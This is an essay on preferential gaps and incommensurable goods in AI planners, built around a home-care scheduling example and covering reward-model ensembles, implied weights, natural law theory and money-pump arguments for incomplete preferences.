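A planner that gives the widow a menu of undominated weeks leaves the decision to her. But she won't want to answer a question about every booking, so the planner also needs to identify which decisions deserve her attention. Wang (2025) argues in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* that current learning agents can't do this. Wang treats a hard choice as a preferential gap and says that neither weighted sums nor Pareto methods can represent one.

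### One front, three kinds of choice

Weighted sums can't identify hard choices because a single set of weights ranks or ties every pair of plans. Pareto methods can't either, because two plans can both be undominated whether one is plainly better, they are equally good, or neither of these is true. For example, three women might face the same choice between A and B but weigh health against company differently.

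| Her weight on health | A against B | If A+ replaces A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A is better, by 6.8 to 3.2 | A+ is better |
| Exactly 0.5 | Equal, at 5 each | A+ is better |
| Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | Gap | Still a gap |

The planner receives the same two vectors for all three women, (8, 2) and (2, 8), so it computes the same front. For the woman with a weight of exactly 0.5, A and B lie on what economists call an indifference curve, a line joining combinations she finds equally good, so she could happily toss a coin. No algorithm can tell from the vectors which woman it is serving, because the vectors contain no information about how she compares the goods.

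The same problem arises when there is only one woman. If A+ is unavailable, F and A are both on the front, although most people would easily rank A above F.

If, to be safe, the planner treated every undominated pair as hard, it would ask her eight unnecessary questions. There are twelve such pairs among the six plans, and only four are gaps when the permissible weights on health run from 0.4 to 0.6.

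### What follows for alignment

Wang draws three consequences, called blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability. Blockage affects strategies that give a machine several objectives in the hope that it will balance them as people do. Adding a reward for company to the one for health doesn't help the planner recognize when the two conflict in a way that calls for the widow's judgment.

People distrust systems that behave in ways they find alien. A planner with equal weights scores A and B the same, so a slightly better exercise program is enough to switch the widow's whole week from friends to treatment. Someone torn between the two weeks would hardly change her mind over such a small improvement.

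Unreliability affects methods that learn from people's preferences, which may record a forced choice as a real preference.

Unreliability seems the best supported of the three, since forced choices do hide gaps. Blockage is easier to overstate. A Pareto front still removes dominated plans and shows people what is possible, so it blocks only the further step of letting the machine decide alone.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), a student journalist put it to Chang that mistakes about hard choices do little harm, because either option is reasonable. Chang compared the machine to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted. The comparison fits the widow, because a planner that chooses for her on every Monday when the choice is hard will, over a year, decide what sort of old age she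 has.

### An ensemble that must agree

Wang recommends using an ensemble, a group of models that judge the same options. Each is a reward model, a program that gives an option a score, and each uses different permissible weights. The agent acts on a ranking only when all the models agree, and treats disagreement as the sign of a hard choice. With three models, the widow's planner would get these results:

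| Pair | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ is better |
| A or F | A | A | A | A is better |
| A or B | B | Tie | A | Hard choice |
| A+ or B | B | A+ | A+ | Hard choice |

Two of the three models put A+ above B, so under a majority rule the system would book A+ without asking. Because Wang's rule requires unanimity, the choice stays hard after the small improvement, as it should. If all three models used a weight of 0.5, they would agree that A and B tie, so the ensemble can also distinguish a gap from equality.

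This is a multi-utility representation in code, with each reward model as a utility function, so it has the same limits. C still ranks below A and B unless someone adds a model that rewards balance. The three models also rank F and B differently, since the one with a weight of 0.6 scores F above B. The planner might then ask the widow to choose between a week with her friends and a plan that works only if the planner deceives her. Someone has to delete F before the ensemble compares plans.

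### Who picks the models?

Suppose a care agency that worries about falls uses two models, with weights of 0.55 and 0.65 on health. Both rank A above B, which looks like consensus to the agency, so the planner books treatment every week and never consults the widow. If the agency adds a model with a weight of 0.95, that model ranks F above A, and the choice now counts as hard. Under a unanimity rule, one disagreeing model is enough to send a question to the widow, so whoever picks the models decides which questions she is asked.

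*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats this sort of decision as political. It applies Chang's idea of parity, which was developed for a single person or authority, to groups of people with a stake in a system. Its "politics of hard choices" includes the debates among parties who have, or want, the power to resolve those choices. For the planner, these parties include the widow, her family, her doctor, the agency and the software company.

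*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) makes a similar point about fairness. The designers of a hiring algorithm must decide whether to treat men and women by the same rules or to aim for equal results. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty-one mathematical definitions of fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions are in general incompatible. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one.

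Incompatibility between definitions doesn't establish parity, because one might still be clearly better for a particular job. But the argument does apply to the ensemble. Agreement among its models can't settle which weights are permissible, because someone has already chosen the models.

### Noise that looks like a gap

Reward models also produce different rankings because of training errors. Suppose an engineer trains three copies with the same weight of 0.5. The true totals are 5.25 for A+ and 5 for B, but random errors can shift the difference by 0.3 either way. Some copies may then rank B first, and the planner will classify the choice as hard even though A+ is narrowly better.

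Wang distinguishes uncertainty from incommensurability, but disagreement between models could come from either. The engineer could find out which by training several copies at each weight. If copies with the same weight disagree, the cause is noise, and more data should reduce it. If copies with the same weight agree but copies with different weights disagree, the cause is the weights.

Sen (2016) draws a similar distinction between two sorts of incomplete ranking in *Reason and Justice*. A gap in a ranking is tentative if more information or reflection might close it, and assertive if it is itself the conclusion of the reasoning. Collecting more answers from the daughter makes sense if the gap is tentative but wastes her time if it is assertive.

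A person's behavior alone may not reveal whether her choice was hard or easy. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it next time too, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis without committing, she may play soccer next time, as if she were indifferent. Villiger concludes that inferring parity from behavior is almost impossible. That seems right about commitment, but it is too pessimistic about drifting, since a small improvement to soccer should win over someone who is indifferent but not someone for whom the two are on a par.

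Villiger suggests having AI flag a possible case of parity when the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well. The first two conditions hold for A and F as much as for A and B, so telling the two pairs apart depends mainly on the third. The ensemble is one way to check that condition, because each permissible weight is a possible explanation of the widow's choices so far.

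### Agents that look for a maximal option

Wang's claim that optimizers can't represent gaps is too strong if it covers every kind of optimizer. Sen calls an option maximal if no other option beats it, and optimal only if it is at least as good as every other. None of the widow's plans is optimal, but A+ and B are both maximal, so by Sen's test she may choose either. An agent can look for maximal options by checking whether anything beats each one, which requires a record of some comparisons but no score.

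In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. After thinking it through, he may be unable to say that one is worse or that they are equally bad. He can still judge both less bad than the destruction of all Iraq, and Sen holds that he can reasonably choose to prevent either attack.

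*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) presents a planner built on this principle. In its example, a gardener named Bob has a robot bee that pollinates his flowers but may run out of battery. Bob most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower. He likes two other outcomes less. In one, which can be called "mixed", the bee pollinates two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. In the other, "tulips only", it pollinates just the tulips. Bob can't compare these two, so he marks them as incomparable, which the planner records differently from indifference.

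The planner turns Bob's preferences into several objectives and searches for a Pareto-optimal policy. In one version of the method, each objective is the probability of an outcome at least as good as a given one, not an amount of tulips or daisies. The table gives these probabilities for two policies, one certain to produce "mixed" and the other certain to produce "tulips only". The first number in each pair is the probability of an outcome at least as good as "mixed", and the second is the probability of one at least as good as "tulips only".

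| Bob's view | "Mixed" policy | "Tulips only" policy | Comparison of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers "mixed" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | "Mixed" dominates |
| He is indifferent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Equal |
| He can't compare them | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Gap |

A Pareto method can therefore separate all three cases if its objectives encode a person's comparisons instead of quantities of each good. An agent can also learn to behave as if it had a gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents in simple grid worlds that learned to perform well at each game length while showing no preference between longer and shorter games.

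These cases are still consistent with a narrower version of Wang's claim. Bob told the planner where his gap was, and the grid-world researchers decided in advance which games their agents should not rank. Neither system identified a hard choice from the value of the goods alone.

### Stopping to ask

Goodman and Chang agree that people should resolve hard choices, but they differ about what machines can contribute. Goodman stresses the limits of machines, arguing that there is no obvious way to tell in advance when hard choices will arise, because a small choice can be hard and an important one easy. Goodman calls it "unconscionable" to delegate hard choices in which people must also commit to a view of what matters to them.

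In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions for people and wants to design them to recognize the hard ones. In the passage Wang quotes, the machine then halts and waits for human input. Chang leads an Oxford research project that is building simplified models of this kind. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives recruitment as an example. When two candidates are on a par, the system flags the choice. The hiring committee then answers what matters most, and its answer shapes both the decision and how the algorithm works afterward.

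Chang also holds that the correct response depends on why neither option is better. A machine may toss a coin if the options are incomparable, or if a vague concept leaves their ranking unsettled, but not if they are on a par. The ensemble can't tell these cases apart, since its models would disagree in the same way in each. In practice, the widow's planner should ask her whenever the stakes are high enough, because asking does no harm if A and B turn out to be incomparable, while tossing a coin may be wrong if they are on a par.

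Wang objects that some decisions must be made too quickly to ask a person. The planner has time to ask the widow when it books a week of care, but not when a carer cancels ten minutes before a taxi arrives and it has to send her either to the clinic or to a friend's house. She could have told it beforehand what to do, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem.

Otherwise the planner has to pick, and Sen defends doing so with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks, though either would have been better than starving. Chang's view also leaves room for picking, because it rules out a coin toss based on how the options relate but treats saving time as a separate kind of reason. Wang's objection therefore shows that the planner needs a default for emergencies, but it doesn't count against asking when there is time. The objection has more force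 against another project described by Oxford's Faculty of Law, in which Goodman leads work to help senior military commanders recognize hard choices in war games and in the field.

### Can a machine resolve a hard choice?

Wang's problem includes resolving hard choices as well as detecting them. A person can resolve one by deliberating and revising her goals, as the widow would if she committed to walking unaided again. Wang holds that no known technique lets a learning agent resolve one by deliberating or by changing its own goals.

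An engineer could easily program a planner to imitate this. Whenever the models disagree, the planner could draw a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 at random and keep it. If it drew 0.6, it would book A+ from then on, as the widow would after committing to walking again. But it would not have settled on that weight for a reason. And even if a planner could revise its goals for good reasons, this one shouldn't, because the life it is planning is hers. The inability Wang describes limits an agent with projects of its own, but it is hardly a defect in an assistant.

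McCay (2025), in *Apples and oranges*, argues that the problem limits machine intelligence itself. A system that excelled at other cognitive tasks but couldn't rationally resolve conflicts between incommensurable values would be only "superish". McCay expects the problem to slow the automation of legal work, for example, but not stop it, and proposes a sort of Turing test for how machines handle such conflicts. A later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, accepts that models may improve and discusses how to measure the improvement. Detecting such conflicts seems easier to score than resolving them, since testers could check whether a system's verdict survives small improvements to either option. Resolutions are harder to score because two sensible people can resolve the same choice in opposite ways.

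A machine can still help a person make up her mind. According to Villiger, a conversation with a language model may lead her to a reason of her own, or she may find a reason in its text and adopt it. Simply doing what the model recommends would not count as committing.

The planner then has to interpret her answer. If she commits to walking again, the planner could discard every health weight below 0.5, and A+ would beat B at all the remaining weights. If she chose A+ only because she was tired of being asked, the same update would turn Monday's careless choice into a standing rule. The planner could avoid this by asking whether her answer applies only to this week or from now on.

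## Does picking one policy put a price on the goods after all?

Suppose the widow's family looks through a menu of undominated weeks and picks plan A, the week of treatment. Nobody in the family has stated an exchange rate between health and company. But plan B would have given her six more points of company and six fewer of health, so a skeptic can say that the family has treated six points of health as worth at least six points of company. The general argument has three premises:

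1. A deployed agent follows one policy.
2. An efficient policy, meaning one on the Pareto front, maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives.
3. To act on such a policy is to treat the goods as exchangeable at those weights.

If all three are true, deploying an agent commensurates the goods, however carefully its designers kept the rewards apart.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the better exercise program (A+) is unavailable and the engineer has deleted F because it requires a lie. The family then chooses among A, B and C, since D is worse than C on both counts.

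### Can an agent avoid following one policy?

A planner that asks the widow every Monday still follows a policy, because asking is one of the actions it can take. Asking leaves the trade-off to her, but only if she answers in time. People may have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997) calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. If the agency needs its bookings by noon and she hasn't decided, the planner will either book something without her answer or book nothing, and a week with no bookings also has a health score and a company score.

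Tossing a coin between A and B is a policy too, and over a year it gives her about equal numbers of each week.

A software company could instead let each household that uses its planner choose its own balance of health and companionship. The company would then not be setting one exchange rate between the two for all its customers, but the planner would still follow a single policy within each home. If the households share a pool of physiotherapists, the care agency also needs a rule for dividing the physiotherapists' hours, and that rule is a single policy for everyone.

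Sen notes that preferences may also depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. The widow may value a week with her friends more if she arranged it herself than if the planner did. The scores are 2 and 8 either way, so an exchange rate calculated from them won't reflect the difference.

Premise 1 is therefore true, but it establishes little by itself, because a single policy can include leaving the trade-off to her.

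### From a policy to its weights

The implied weights of a policy are the weights under which it would have been the best choice. Geometry explains why an efficient policy has them. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its health score on the horizontal axis and its company score on the vertical axis. Qiu and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomize, the points it can reach form a convex polytope, which for two goods is a polygon with no dents.

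If a policy is on the front, no reachable point is both higher and farther to the right, so the region above and to the right of the policy doesn't overlap the polygon. A straight line can always separate two regions that have no dents and don't overlap. This line touches the polygon at the chosen policy, and every other reachable point is on or below it. Its slope gives the weights at which a loss of one good along the line exactly cancels a gain in the other. Every point on the line therefore has the same weighted sum, and no reachable point has a higher one. With three or more goods, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, called a supporting hyperplane.

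Qiu and colleagues add that if all the weights are positive, the policies found this way are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. A weight of zero also allows wasteful policies. If company has zero weight, for example, A ties with an otherwise identical week in which the neighbor doesn't call.

The weights may reveal very little about the family, as the table shows.

| The family's choice | Weights on health that make it best |
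|---|---|
| A every week | 0.5 to 1 |
| B every week | 0 to 0.5 |
| A and B equally often | Exactly 0.5 |
| A in nine weeks out of ten, otherwise B | Exactly 0.5 |
| C every week, with no mixing allowed | None |

Plan A is at a corner of the polygon, where many different lines can touch it, so choosing A shows only that the family gives health a weight of at least 0.5. They might think a point of health is worth one point of company, or nineteen points if the weight is 0.95.

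Every mixture of A and B, including the even one, seems to reveal the same precise valuation, a weight of 0.5. That weight comes from the scores of the two plans, not from how the family chose between them. It can't explain the even split either, because at that weight A, B and all their mixtures have equal totals. If the planner asks the widow each Monday and she picks A seven times out of ten, her averages are 6.2 for health and 3.8 for company. These again imply a weight of exactly 0.5, even if she had a different reason every week.

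No set of weights makes C optimal. If the planner may mix A and B, C isn't efficient, so premise 2 doesn't apply to it. If the policy family rules out mixing, C is efficient and premise 2 is false.

A defender gains nothing by weakening the premise to say that C maximizes some function of the scores, such as the lower of the two. An engineer can write such a function for any choice, so its existence doesn't show that the choice sets an exchange rate between the goods. The lower-score rule, for example, has none at C, because no gain in health would make up for a fall in company below 4.

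Premise 2 therefore holds for agents that are efficient and allowed to randomize. But trained agents often only approximate the front, and a policy slightly inside it has no exact implied weights.

### Do the weights explain the choice?

The best reason to believe premise 3 is that an efficient policy must be consistent across all its decisions. Suppose a policy gives up two points of company in January to gain one point of health. In June it refuses to give up one point of company to gain two points of health. Reversing both decisions would leave the widow with one more point of each good over the year, so the policy was not efficient. If the planner may mix plans, a single set of weights must fit every decision an efficient policy makes.

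The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Wiggins, who calls two values incommensurable if they don't trade off in any general way across all the situations in which people choose between them. An efficient policy does trade goods off in a general way, at least across the situations it covers, so in Wiggins's sense it behaves as if they were commensurable.

But describing a choice with weights doesn't show that the weights were the reason for it. Koons distinguishes the claim that numbers can represent a person's choices after the fact from the claim that the numbers make those choices rational. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage have defended the first claim by showing that people whose choices can't be represented this way can be led into self-defeating combinations of choices. Though he is a critic of the new natural law theorists, Koons concedes that there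 is "little or no reason" to accept the second. He adds that the decision theorists' arguments require only that people adopt some permissible weighting, which the new natural law theorists already allow.

Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options supports the same reply. The family may have picked A because no available plan was better, while accepting that B wasn't worse. A weight of 0.7 on health makes A the best plan, but it also scores A above B, 6.2 to 3.8, and the family never judged A better than B. The small-improvement argument also rules out treating the two plans as equally good.

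The two descriptions imply different behavior when the options change. A planner that stores a weight of 0.7 and applies it to next month's plans trades health for company at that rate, so Premise 3 is true of it. Premise 3 is false of a planner that makes the same bookings this week but repeats plan A until something changes and then goes back to the family, because it does not apply a rate to new options.

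Most learning agents are closer to the first. A family can read a one-week plan in full, but a trained policy also determines what happens when she catches a cold, a carer is late or a friend turns up unannounced. People who choose such a policy by its average scores accept thousands of decisions they have never looked at. Even if they had no exchange rate in mind, the agent will apply one for them.

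### Finnis on choosing without a measure

Natural law theorists accept that people end up with priorities but deny that reason can discover an exchange rate between goods before anyone has chosen. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, Finnis (1990) argues that if one option were best on a single scale, the reasons for the alternatives would lose their appeal and no morally significant choice would remain. He accepts in an added note that the same is true when one option dominates all the others, so he should have no objection to deleting dominated plans.

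Finnis also says that after a choice, the factors in favor of the chosen option usually seem to the chooser to outweigh the rest, as if she had found the right answer. In his view, she made it the right answer for herself by choosing it. It is easy to make the same mistake with implied weights, because an engineer calculates them from a choice that somebody has already made. An earlier book by Joseph Boyle, Germain Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen, which Koons quotes, describes the chooser as "making commensurable what was not commensurable". A new natural lawyer can therefore agree that deployment commensurates the goods in the sense that someone sets a priority between them, but she will reject the claim that they had a rate of exchange all along.

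One way to set a priority well is to make the kind of personal commitment that Chang and the new natural lawyers both describe. If the widow has resolved to walk unaided again, she can accept a lonely week of physiotherapy without believing that health is worth more than friendship.

When a choice affects other people, Finnis relies on the Golden Rule, under which people should not impose on others what they would not want to accept themselves. To apply it, a person must know which burdens she considers too great. She can't work this out by reason, because the burdens have no common measure, so she has to consult her feelings about them as she remembers or imagines them. Reason then requires her to use the same standard for others as for herself. If the widow's daughter would find a month without friends unbearable, she can't fairly impose one on her mother for a gain in health that she herself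 would not accept as compensation.

According to George, the legal philosopher R. George Wright argued that if goods are incommensurable, nobody can have a conclusive moral reason to interrupt a cup of coffee to rescue someone. The same rule answers this argument. Hardly anyone would accept being left to die so that a stranger could finish a drink, so the drinker can't fairly leave someone else to die.

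Communities set priorities by decision. Finnis asks whether it is fair to expose people to the risks of traffic moving faster than 10 miles per hour. In most places it is, because the community has decided by law and custom to accept those risks. Another community could reasonably keep to 10 miles per hour and accept the economic costs. But it would be unreasonable for a man to drive at 60 and, after a collision, complain that the other driver was negligent simply for exceeding 10.

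Judges are in a similar position when past law favors one answer and moral soundness favors another. Lawyers speak of balancing the two. Finnis writes that without a common measure, balancing can only mean keeping all the relevant factors conscientiously in mind and then choosing. In the highest court, the judges vote, and the majority's choice becomes the right answer for that legal system.

Critics doubt that any of this justifies a choice. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, places choices that rest on feelings or the will outside practical reason. Koons adds that feelings conflict with one another. On Monday the widow may feel most drawn to her friends, but expect to enjoy a quiet week at home more, and know she would most regret giving up her walking. Koons also objects that a commitment can't settle anything if a person may cancel it whenever she likes.

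Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, sets a lower standard. Reason may permit a choice without requiring it, and such a choice is rational if the chooser can give a reason for preferring it that no other reason defeats. The widow's resolve to walk again meets this standard even though other sensible people would not share it. She may revise the commitment later, but it can guide her until she does, as a decision to learn the piano guides how someone spends her evenings.

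The critics have a better case about feelings. In the Golden Rule, feelings only have to serve as a common standard for oneself and others, which they can do without justifying anything. But the widow's choice between A and B may burden nobody else, in which case fairness doesn't decide it. If she has no relevant commitment, Finnis leaves her with feelings that may conflict.

### Is a weight slider a commitment or a measurement?

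Some multi-objective systems let a user set the weights with a slider. Mather explains how a fixed ratio creates a common measure. Suppose overall competence depends on two criteria, and the first counts twice as much as the second. Someone who scores 70 and 50 then beats someone who scores 60 on both, by 190 to 180, even though no single instrument measures both criteria. A common measure requires only a rule that turns the scores into a verdict without further judgment. A slider gives the planner such a rule for health and company.

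If the slider measures how much the widow values each good, she can set it wrong, and other evidence might be more accurate. When she cancels three physiotherapy sessions in a row, the software could infer that she values health less than the slider shows and adjust it for her. But if the slider expresses a commitment, the cancellations may mean that she has failed to keep it or that she has changed her mind. The software would have to ask her which, and should not move the slider itself.

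Engineers such as Qiu and colleagues have a third use in mind, which is control. By this standard, a slider works well if the widow can use it to get the week she wants. She can move it until the screen shows a week that suits her, without having a number in mind. The weight implied by the slider's final position is a by-product of her choice.

Problems arise when the software reuses the number. With A, B and C available, every position above 0.5 shows her plan A, so she might stop at 0.55 or 0.65 and see no difference. Suppose a day center then opens nearby, where patients exercise together and stay for lunch, and a week there scores 5 for health and 6.5 for company.

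| Stored weight on health | A | B | Day center | What the planner books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.30 | 4.70 | 5.68 | Day center |
| 0.65 | 5.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 | A |

The planner now treats the number as a measurement, though she used it only as a control. It would be more accurate to store what her choice implied, which is a weight somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The day center beats A in the lower part of that range and loses to it in the upper part, so the stored range would show that the planner needs her input.

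A slider can still record a commitment, but only poorly, because the number leaves out what she is committed to. If the planner were given her goal of walking unaided again, it could check whether the exercise at the day center would be enough, but a weight of 0.65 doesn't indicate that there is anything to check.

### Unstated prices and lost lives

An economist could reply that refusing to state a rate of exchange between the goods harms people. Decisions made without a common rate tend to be inconsistent, as January's and June's were, and in public safety this kind of inconsistency can lead to deaths.

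The classic evidence comes from Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. They gathered published economic analyses of 587 American measures that reduce the risk of premature death through medicine, the prevention of fatal injuries or the control of toxic substances. They revised the estimates where they could to make them comparable, then calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Toxin controls were the least cost-effective group, and many of them cost tens of millions of dollars per year of life saved.

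A report from the think tank NCPA gives a less extreme example. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus refineries cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved.

In a follow-up study of 185 interventions, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money differently would save another 60,200 lives a year, or that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the existing spending pattern "statistical murder".

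In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputes these figures, pointing out that many of the measures had never been implemented. The follow-up study included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented 11. Tengs later stated that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of all 185 interventions. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the unimplemented EPA measures as at least partly in force, and reallocated money that nobody was spending on them. No agency had even proposed the $99 billion measure, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills. Regulators had often rejected the expensive controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits.

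This criticism makes the figure of 60,200 unreliable, but it doesn't show that actual spending was consistent. Heinzerling's other objection, that the calculations ignored every benefit except lives saved, matters more for plural goods. If a pollution rule also prevents chronic illness and protects a river, dividing its whole cost by the years of life it saves makes it look wasteful. Two programs with very different costs per year of life saved may both be reasonable if the more expensive one also serves other goods.

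When only one good is at stake, a natural law theorist can accept much of the economist's case. Finnis objects to adding up different goods, but his objection doesn't cover finding the most efficient means to a single limited goal. Moving a fixed budget to the programs that save the most years of life compares life only with life. Because cheaper programs are funded first, this does produce something like a price, which is the cost per year of life in the last program funded. But that figure would rise if the legislature doubled the budget, even if nobody changed their view of what life is worth.

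In a note on the speed limit, Finnis also accepts that a community's decision should be consistent with its tolerance of other threats to life and limb. The economist is therefore right that people should check their unstated trade-offs, and implied weights let them do so. Suppose the agency's planner gives up three points of company for one point of health for the widow, but won't give up one point of company for three points of health for another client in the same condition. If the second client asked for this, there is nothing to correct. But if the only difference is that his son complains more loudly, the agency is treating the widow unfairly. It can discover this without deciding what health and company are really worth.

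Finnis rejects a common rate of exchange for everything. He criticizes the economic analysis of law for trying to settle every serious social question by how much people would pay for each option. He also objects that it draws no distinction in principle between paying for the right to injure someone deliberately and paying to skip a precaution that would prevent an equal number of accidental injuries.

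### Who sets the weights?

People influence the trade-off at every stage of a project, and often the person doing so would not describe the decision as weighing anything. For the home-care planner, the stages might look like this:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as company | Engineer and nurses | If nurses' visits count, A scores 4 for company, and choosing A implies a health weight of only 0.4 or more |
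| How much care to fund | Agency or public insurer | If the budget doesn't cover daily physiotherapy, A never reaches the menu |
| Whether plans may alternate | Engineer | If they may, C is no longer efficient |
| Which policy to run | Widow or family | A implies a health weight of at least 0.5, and B a weight of at most 0.5 |
| Which weight to store for new plans | Software company | A weight of 0.55 sends her to the day center, and 0.65 keeps her on A |
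| Whether to ask her each week | Software company and agency | If the planner asks, her answer can replace the stored weight |

By Finnis's standards, the decisions on this list belong to different people. A public body may set the budget, like a speed limit, without proving that the amount is correct, provided that the people who set it would accept the same limits on their own care. The choice between treatment and friends belongs to the widow, because only she can make the commitment that would settle it. If her family chooses for her, they must at least apply the Golden Rule.

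The stored weight is harder to defend. Neither the widow nor her family has compared the day center with plan A when it opens, and the programmer probably chose to save the slider's position for convenience.

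## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences act sensibly over time and under risk?

A planner that stores no weight has to choose again whenever its options change, and a series of reasonable choices can still end badly. Suppose the planner has booked A+, the week of treatment with the better exercise program. On Friday the agency offers to exchange it for B, the week with friends. The widow has a preferential gap between the two, so the planner may accept. On Saturday the agency offers to exchange B for A, which has the ordinary exercise program. She has a gap between these two as well, so the planner may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A, which is worse for her than the A+ it gave up on Friday.

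Philosophers call this kind of series a money pump, because a trader could repeat it and make a small profit each time. If the argument works against gaps, rationality requires completeness, and a sensible planner must rank A against B.

### A pump that forces the loss

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness without relying on these two trades. The planner may accept the second trade but doesn't have to. If it stops at B, the agency has only swapped one week for another and may have gained nothing. The planner can also protect itself by refusing the first trade, since accepting could leave it with A and couldn't lead to anything better than A+. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent must take this precaution, then constructs a series of offers in which the precaution causes the loss.

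The series includes two more plans, A− and B−. A− scores 7.5 for health and 2 for company, half a point less health than A. B− scores 2 for health and 7.5 for company, half a point less company than B. With permissible weights on health from 0.4 to 0.6, there is a gap between every version of A and every version of B. The planner starts with A+ and receives up to four offers.

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If it refuses |
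|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A, and the offers end | It goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A−, and the offers end | It goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B, and the offers end | It goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B− | It keeps A+ |

The planner could keep A+ by refusing every offer, but suppose it reasons backward from the last one. At offer 4, it may choose either B− or A+. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get it anything better than B, so it would accept B as a precaution. Offer 2 is then a choice between A− and B, and it may take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A−, which is worse than A, and couldn't get it anything better than A. So it accepts offer 1 and gives up A+ for A.

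The argument relies on the premise that only the options still open should affect a choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. At offer 4, the planner can no longer have B, so having refused B gives it no reason to refuse B−. Without this premise, the planner could count on itself to refuse B− and wouldn't need the precaution.

Gustafsson adds that completeness does not require anyone to rank every pair of options in advance. A rational person needs only a method for ranking whatever options she compares, just as a calculator needs only a method for working out whatever sum someone enters, rather than a stored answer to every sum. But new natural lawyers think reason cannot supply a method that always ranks treatment against friendship.

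### Remembering past refusals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's defense in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* is that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the planner may keep B but may not take A. In the longer series, it won't accept B− after refusing B, or A− after refusing A. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to A+ or B. A+ is better than A, and B is not worse than A, so the planner has no reason to accept A.

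Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, excludes any that leads to something worse than another plan would, and doesn't return to an excluded plan. On Friday the planner can keep A+, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and then to A. The last plan is worse than the first, so the rule excludes it, and the planner may choose either of the others.

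Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. One version of the proof covers agents that reconsider their plans at every step, and assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Another version, for agents that reason backward, doesn't need that assumption.

These rules break Gustafsson's separability premise. If two planners both hold B on Saturday and are both offered A, the rules let only the one that never had A+ accept. One can fairly ask why a lost option should matter to a person who can no longer have it. This is easier for an engineer to answer, because she is choosing a rule for the whole series of offers, and this rule protects the widow from a needless loss. However, she has to add past refusals to the planner's state.

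The money pump therefore shows that a machine with gaps in its preferences needs a plan or a memory, not that it needs complete preferences. The memory should also have limits, because turning down A+ for one week in March gives the planner no reason to refuse A in June, when the widow needs care for a different week.

### Do such rules fill the gaps?

Someone who watched the planner only on Saturday, when it has to keep B and refuse A, would think it preferred B. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that choices will keep being forced in this way until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete.

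According to Petersen, an agent that knows which choices lie ahead picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then carries it out. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare hay with water. Once it walks toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, even though it never preferred hay to water.

Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. If the planner gives up A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A, the rule closes the gap between A and B. But Petersen proves that the agent can still choose freely among options with gaps between them, as long as no other option beats them. A+ and B meet this condition, so the gap between them remains however many offers arrive.

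Petersen also proves a general lower bound on how many options remain open. The proof assumes that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. The widow's plans don't meet this condition, because A and B are both better than C, and so comparable with it, but they aren't comparable with each other.

When the rule does close a gap, it does so without setting how much company is worth in terms of health. The planner refuses A because it gave up A+, which is better for her health and no worse for company.

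A commenter on Petersen's essay objects that an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it has completed its preferences at the start. Petersen distinguishes the plans an agent may choose from the one it does choose, but the commenter cares only about how the agent will behave. The objection is serious if the planner picks a year of B on January 1. By February, it would be putting friends ahead of health every week, and the widow would have had no say. A plan to ask her every Monday avoids this. Petersen's rule allows such a plan but doesn't require it, so the designer must require it.

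### Bargaining away a gap

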